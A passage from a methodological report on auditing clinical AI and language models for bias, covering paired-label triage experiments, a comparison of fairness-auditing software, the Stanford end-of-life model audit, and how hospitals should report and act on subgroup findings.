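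Wang and colleagues then arranged five copies of a model into a team that discussed each case and decided jointly. They tried four designs that varied which copies could read one another's answers. In all 20 combinations of model and design, the team assigned more urgent care on average to the Black version of a case, by a small margin of 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. Hiding race from the final decision step barely changed this gap, because the earlier answers already differed. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

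Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In one rerun, the team's decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 written explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

They tested race and sex separately, but the method also works well for combinations. An auditor can write every case as a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, and check whether the effect for Black women, relative to white men, exceeds the sum of the effects for white women and Black men. Suppose the effects fail to add up in one case out of ten, each time by one changed recommendation. Then 1,000 cases would be enough to estimate the average excess to within about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 points in the earlier example with 100 real positives per cell. A test this precise can detect trivial shifts, so the auditor should decide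 beforehand how large a shift must be to count as a finding.

### What a changed label can measure

A paired audit copies a patient's case and changes only the group label, keeping the original symptoms, history and readings. It therefore measures how a model responds to the label, not how often the model is wrong about real patients from the group. Those patients may have different symptoms, incomplete family histories or oxygen readings that are too high because of a faulty sensor.

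A model can therefore pass this test perfectly and still predict poorly for the group. Doctor AI, the model in the FairLens audit, would pass because it received none of the audited attributes as inputs. The colorectal cancer score that did not use race would also pass, although it underestimated risk for Black participants.

Sometimes a model should change its answer when the patient's label changes. Sex changes the likely causes of abdominal pain, and an unhoused patient with an infected wound may need a hospital bed that someone with a home does not. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk of counting such changes as errors by testing sex labels only on cases where they judged sex irrelevant. Other auditors can ask clinicians to decide, before seeing any output, which labels should matter in which cases. This also catches models that give the same answer to every version of a case when the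 answer should have changed with the label.

Race in the triage study is a harder case. For the 60 cases with a usable recorded triage level, the models' average error was nearly equal for the Black and White versions. In four of the five models it was slightly smaller for the Black version, because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, and the Black label shifted ratings toward greater urgency. Wang and colleagues argue against treating that shift as a correction, because care should depend on what patients need rather than who they are, and unnecessary urgency uses up limited staff and exposes patients to needless tests. Their argument is strong where two descriptions are identical and race has no bearing on the complaint. But the comparison with recorded triage levels cannot show which version received the right care, because the hospital's decisions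 may have been too slow for some patients and too quick for others.

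## Auditing tools and audits in hospitals

Ready-made software can calculate subgroup results from a model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and a column for each patient attribute. The packages differ in which groups they form and how they treat small ones, and most leave the statistical safeguards to the auditor.

### Seven tools compared

Aequitas, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are packages for any kind of prediction. FairVis is a 2019 research prototype for exploring groups on interactive charts. The other three tools were built for medicine. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a toolbox designed mainly for medical imaging. FairCareAI (version 0.3.0, July 2026) generates audit reports for hospital committees. *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* describes EquiLense, which Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried out on the records of 59,047 surgical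 patients.

In this table, "no" means that the tool's documentation or paper describes no such feature.

| Tool | Intersectional groups | Minimum size | Intervals | Correction for many tests | Ranking of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Not automatically | Only for charts, set by the user | No | No, tests each result at 0.05 | No |
| Fairlearn | Yes | No, but can show counts | Optional bootstrap | No | No, gives the highest and lowest result and the gap |
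| AI Fairness 360 | If the user defines them | No | No | No | No, but a separate scan searches for one worst group |
| FairVis | Yes | No default, but shows sizes | No | No | By a measure the user picks |
| meval | Yes, up to a chosen number of attributes | Set by the user | Yes | Yes | By p-value and size of gap together |
| FairCareAI | If the user asks for them | 100, with a warning | Bootstrap | No | No, marks results as pass, warning or flag |
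| EquiLense | No | No | No | No | No, sorts gaps into low, moderate and high |

Some of these limits are easy to get around. An auditor can add a column with values such as "Black women", and Aequitas will treat it like any other attribute. The lack of statistical tests is harder to work around. Sutariya and Petersen point out that neither AI Fairness 360 nor Fairlearn includes them.

Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* strongly recommends showing the count for every combined group, because some may have very few members or none. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* adds that overlapping intervals do not prove that two groups are equal. Fairlearn computes these intervals with an ordinary bootstrap, which can give an interval of zero width in a tiny group. For proportions, meval uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem.

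Unlike the other tools, EquiLense finds pairs of clinically similar patients and averages the absolute difference between their predicted risks. In a model that predicts delirium after surgery, the average difference was 0.119 between a white and an Asian patient and 0.074 between two white patients. The score doesn't use outcomes, so it cannot show which patient's prediction was right. Xu and colleagues describe it as a screening measure and advise caution about one result that depended on 32 Native American patients.

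### How meval tests and ranks groups

meval compares each group with its complement, meaning the patients who differ from the group on every attribute that defines it. For women under 25, the complement is everyone aged 25 or over who is not a woman. Young men and older women are on neither side of the comparison. Sutariya and Petersen chose this design because testing every pair of groups would take far more tests.

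A permutation test then gives each group a p-value, and meval applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For ten tests at the 5% level, meval compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its limit. Holm–Bonferroni gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction with slightly more power.

Comparing a group with its complement can hide the failures that intersectional audits are meant to find. In the fairness gerrymandering example, the model flags every Black man and every white woman with the condition, but no Black women and no white men. The complement of Black women is white men, and the model misses every patient with the condition in both groups, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for the other three groups. Comparing Black women with all other patients would give a gap of 67 percentage points. meval still shows each group's sensitivity,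 so a careful reader could notice the problem, but no test would detect it.

When there are too many groups to display, meval selects the most "interesting" ones. It ranks the groups by p-value, ranks them again by the size of the gap, adds the two ranks, and puts the lowest sum first. The example below applies this rule to the four invented groups from the discussion of significant excess, where sensitivity outside each group is 0.80. The p-values are one-sided and exact.

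| Group | Flagged | Gap | p-value | Rank by gap | Rank by p-value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 of 100 | −0.20 | under 0.0001 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 2 of 5 | −0.40 | 0.058 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 760 of 1,000 | −0.04 | 0.001 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 13 of 20 | −0.15 | 0.087 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The rule favours groups that place fairly high on both lists, and it puts B first, which seems right. But A comes second with only five patients, because having the largest gap makes up for its weak evidence. Ranks also ignore how far apart the values are, so D gains only one place from a p-value more than 50 times smaller than A's.

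Adding other groups to the audit can even reverse the order of two groups. Suppose the auditor adds two groups, and the model flagged 7 of 10 positives in each. Their gaps are larger than D's, so D drops to sixth place by gap and C overtakes it in the ranking, although nothing about C or D has changed. An intersectional audit has many groups this small. The ranking is a reasonable way to choose which groups to display, but the corrected p-values and intervals are better evidence of a real failure.

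### How defaults change the result

By default, Aequitas compares each group with the largest group for the same attribute. Aequitas' *Understanding Output* works through an example in which a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair. Applied to the miss rates of the four groups in the earlier table of disparity scores (a different set from the four above), the rule gives these verdicts:

| Group | Miss rate | Ratio to the largest group | Verdict | Ratio to the lowest rate | Verdict |
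|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 1.00 | reference | 2.40 | unfair |
| B | 10% | 0.42 | unfair | 1.00 | reference |
| C | 16% | 0.67 | unfair | 1.60 | unfair |
| D | 30% | 1.25 | fair | 3.00 | unfair |

With A as the default reference, the worst-served group, D, passes, while B and C fail because the model misses fewer of their patients. Aequitas also lets the auditor use the group with the lowest miss rate as the reference, in which case D fails by the widest margin. If the auditor keeps A as the reference but compares sensitivities instead of miss rates, the ratios for B, C and D are 1.18, 1.11 and 0.92, and every group passes.

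The band comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, which compares the shares of applicants an employer selects. FairCareAI uses the same band for the share of patients a model flags. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* links the rule to a very common misuse of fairness measures.

The band does not adjust for sample size. Suppose a model misses 20% of cases in every group, and one group has ten positives. The group passes only if the model misses exactly two of them, because one miss gives a ratio of 0.5 and three give 1.5. This happens 30% of the time, so a model with no disparity would fail about 70% of audits. Aequitas labels a model unfair overall if any group fails any of the chosen measures. Its sample data include a group of 18 people.

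FairCareAI has defaults for several other choices. Its reference groups are white, male, commercially insured and English-speaking patients. It accepts differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity or false positive rate, whereas EquiLense classes a difference of 3.9 points as moderate. Its default threshold for acting on a predicted risk is 50%. If the hospital's doctors act at 15%, an auditor who leaves that setting unchanged will measure error rates at the wrong threshold.

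Minimum group sizes vary just as much. FairCareAI warns about groups with fewer than 100 patients, while the default minimum in EquiBoots, another Python package, is 10.

FairCareAI produces a long report for data scientists and a three-to-five-page version for the committee that decides whether to use the model. The short version leaves out the descriptive statistics and the disparity analysis with its confidence intervals. Committee members can check in the long report whether a flag is based on 1,000 patients or 12.

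### The Stanford audit

Software can do only part of an audit, as the 2022 audit by Lu and colleagues shows. Stanford Health Care was considering two models to help choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a person would want near the end of life. Both models estimate the risk of death within a year. The Epic End-of-Life Index, made by the company that supplies the hospital's record software, uses 46 inputs and covers all adult patients. Stanford's own model uses 13,189 inputs and covers only patients currently in hospital.

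Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the auditors counted as positives the patients whose death would not surprise their doctor, within two years in primary care and one year elsewhere. To encourage doctors to reply, they gave out chocolates, and 70 of the 79 primary care clinicians they contacted responded. The audit produced five datasets:

| Setting | Model | Records | Positives | Sensitivity |
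|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 338 | 68 | 0.37 |
| Cancer inpatients | Epic | 150 | 105 | 0.27 |
| Cancer inpatients | Stanford | 114 | 79 | 0.89 |
| General inpatients | Epic | 305 | 133 | 0.20 |
| General inpatients | Stanford | 225 | 99 | 0.69 |

The Stanford model's higher sensitivity came partly from flagging more people. Among cancer inpatients it flagged 75%, compared with 21% for the Epic model. When either model flagged a patient, the doctor agreed at least 76% of the time in every setting.

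Lu and colleagues calculated the sample sizes they needed in advance, but only for calibration across all patients. They needed 19 records for cancer inpatients. They collected many more, then divided them by sex, by ten-year age band, by ethnicity and race, and by ethnicity and race combined with sex.

They found no differences by sex alone. The most worrying result was the Epic model's performance on Hispanic or Latino cancer inpatients whose recorded race was "Other". Of the positives in this group, the model flagged two of the nine women and none of the 13 men. It also gave these patients very low risks. For the men, its predictions added up to 1.4 positives, while the doctors had named 13, about nine times as many. Across all cancer inpatients, the doctors named three times as many positives as the model predicted.

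Lu and colleagues present this as a case where combining attributes revealed which patients were affected, but the split between men and women could easily be chance. If the two flags among these 22 patients had fallen at random, both would have gone to women about 16% of the time. The evidence for a problem affecting Hispanic patients of both sexes is somewhat stronger. The model flagged 2 of these 22 patients and 26 of the 83 other positives, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03 for the difference, before correcting for the many groups in the audit.

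The Epic model also missed all three positives among Hispanic men with race "Other" in general medicine and the only one in primary care, so it flagged none of the 17 in total. If the model had worked as well for these men as for other patients in each setting, it would miss all 17 about 0.3% of the time, though some of the records may belong to the same man. Age might also explain part of the result, since the model flagged none of the eight positives among cancer inpatients in their thirties, and the audit did not combine ethnicity with age.

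The model may have underestimated these men's risk, or the doctors may have overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the doctors labelled a similar share of cancer inpatients as positive in each ethnic group, but they say that only the patients' actual outcomes could settle the question.

The demographic data were another weakness. A check at one of Stanford's family medicine clinics found that recorded race and ethnicity often disagreed with what patients said about themselves, and Lu and colleagues assume their own data have the same fault. Eight of the ten clinicians and programme leaders who answered a survey after seeing the results named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. About a quarter of the doctors' answers for the Epic model and 44–45% of those for Stanford's were also dropped because they had no matching prediction or demographic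 data.

The work took an average of 115 staff hours per setting, or 344 hours in total, over eight to ten months. Data processing and analysis took 48 hours per setting. Asking doctors for answers and organising the chocolates took 24 hours each. The doctors needed about seven hours. Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating the work would take 75 hours per setting.

### How many hospitals check for bias

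In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Roughly 29% of all US hospitals had therefore checked a model for bias.

Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to check. The survey is three years old, and the share may well have risen since. The share is also a poor measure of the checks' quality, because a hospital could truthfully answer "yes" whether it had compared men with women once or tested every combined group.

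### A published audit from October 2026

Published audits still often flag groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the study of deaths after intensive care admission described earlier, divided 9,806 test patients into 18 groups by race, sex, age and type of intensive care unit. None of the groups combined attributes. The researchers flagged a group if its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall value, or if its average predicted risk differed from the observed death rate by more than 2 percentage points. Five groups met one of these conditions:

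| Group | Patients | Reason for the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | AUROC 0.853, against 0.897 overall |
| Mixed medical and surgical unit | 1,559 | AUROC 0.857 |
| Black patients | 895 | Predicted risk 2.4 points too high |
| "Other or Unknown" race | 1,826 | Predicted risk 3.0 points too low |
| Other types of unit | 819 | Predicted risk 2.2 points too high |

The researchers say that these results are exploratory and that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. With 18 groups and two conditions, they ran 36 checks. By a rough calculation, the flags for the oldest patients and for "Other or Unknown" would remain after a Bonferroni correction, the flag for Black patients probably would not, and the other two are borderline.

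Fixed cut-offs were also a problem for the unflagged groups. The medical intensive care unit went unflagged because its AUROC of 0.8673 was 0.0004 above the cut-off of 0.8669. Its interval, 0.846 to 0.887, lies entirely below the overall AUROC, so the evidence that the model does worse there is fairly strong. Hispanic patients also went unflagged, but their interval ran from 0.81 to 0.94. With about 28 deaths in that group, the audit could neither detect a moderate problem nor rule one out.

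### What should follow a flag

Clinicians should first read the charts of patients in the group whom the model missed. They may find a wrongly coded outcome, a patient in the wrong group, a missing laboratory value or one person counted more than once. They should also read charts of patients the model flagged, and of missed patients from other groups, without knowing the model's output. If they reread only the group's misses, they will correct errors that count against the model but leave those that count in its favour.

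A chart review of the 13 records at Stanford could show how many different men they belong to, how old the men were and whether any of the model's inputs were missing. After a year, it could also show which of the men had died, and those outcomes could replace the doctors' predictions.

The auditor next tests new patients, writing down the group, the measure and the result that would confirm the problem before seeing any data. For example, the auditor might plan to collect 20 new positives among Hispanic men and confirm the failure if the Epic model flags no more than one. This would happen less than 2% of the time if the true sensitivity is 0.27, as it was for cancer inpatients overall, and about 74% of the time if it is 0.05. Stanford's two cancer doctors recorded 13 such positives in seven months, so collecting 20 would take about 11 months. In the meantime, the hospital can protect these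 patients by having doctors consider each of them for the conversation, whatever the model predicts.

The hospital then has to make a decision:

- **Recalibrate** if the model puts patients in the group in the right order but gives them risks that are too high or too low. Recalibration cannot repair a poor order. It also needs enough data, because correcting a gap that arose by chance makes future predictions worse. A correction for one ethnic group uses ethnicity as an input, so it needs legal review. At Stanford, where the Epic model gave low risks to nearly everyone, a lower threshold for all patients might have helped without one.
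- **Restrict** the model if it fails the group and nobody can repair it soon. The hospital might stop using it for those patients or in that department, or let its flags add care but never let a missing flag rule care out. It could also change models. Stanford's own model did not show the same weakness for Hispanic men with cancer, although it flagged far more patients.
- **Keep** the model if the new data show that it meets the hospital's standard for the group. If the result is still unclear, the hospital should record why it kept the model, who will check it again and when.

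### What to report for each group

Lu and colleagues recommend reporting results as fractions with confidence intervals, and they planned to use exact intervals in future work. A fuller list includes whatever a reader needs to judge whether a poor result could be chance. This is how it might look for the Hispanic men with cancer at Stanford:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of the group and source of the labels | Ethnicity, race and sex fields in the health record, probably with errors |
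| How the auditor chose the group | One of all the combinations of ethnicity, race and sex in the data |
| Records and positives | 17 records and 13 positives, possibly with repeat admissions |
| Result as a fraction, with an exact interval | 0 of 13, interval 0 to 0.25 |
| Comparison | 28 of the 92 other positives, or 0.30 |
| False alarms | 0 of 4 |
| Calibration | 1.4 positives predicted, 13 observed |
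| Number of groups tested and correction | Dozens of groups, no correction |
| Smallest failure the test would usually detect | A true sensitivity below about 0.02 |
| Records left out | 52 of 202 for all cancer inpatients |
| Verdict and next step | Possible failure, to be tested on new patients |

Audits most often omit the row on detectable failures. With 13 positives and an overall sensitivity of 0.27, only an observed sensitivity of zero would be significant at the 5% level, so the audit would usually have missed even a true sensitivity of 0.10. A report should give the same details for groups with good results and for groups too small to test. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the model works well for a group or the group was too small to test.
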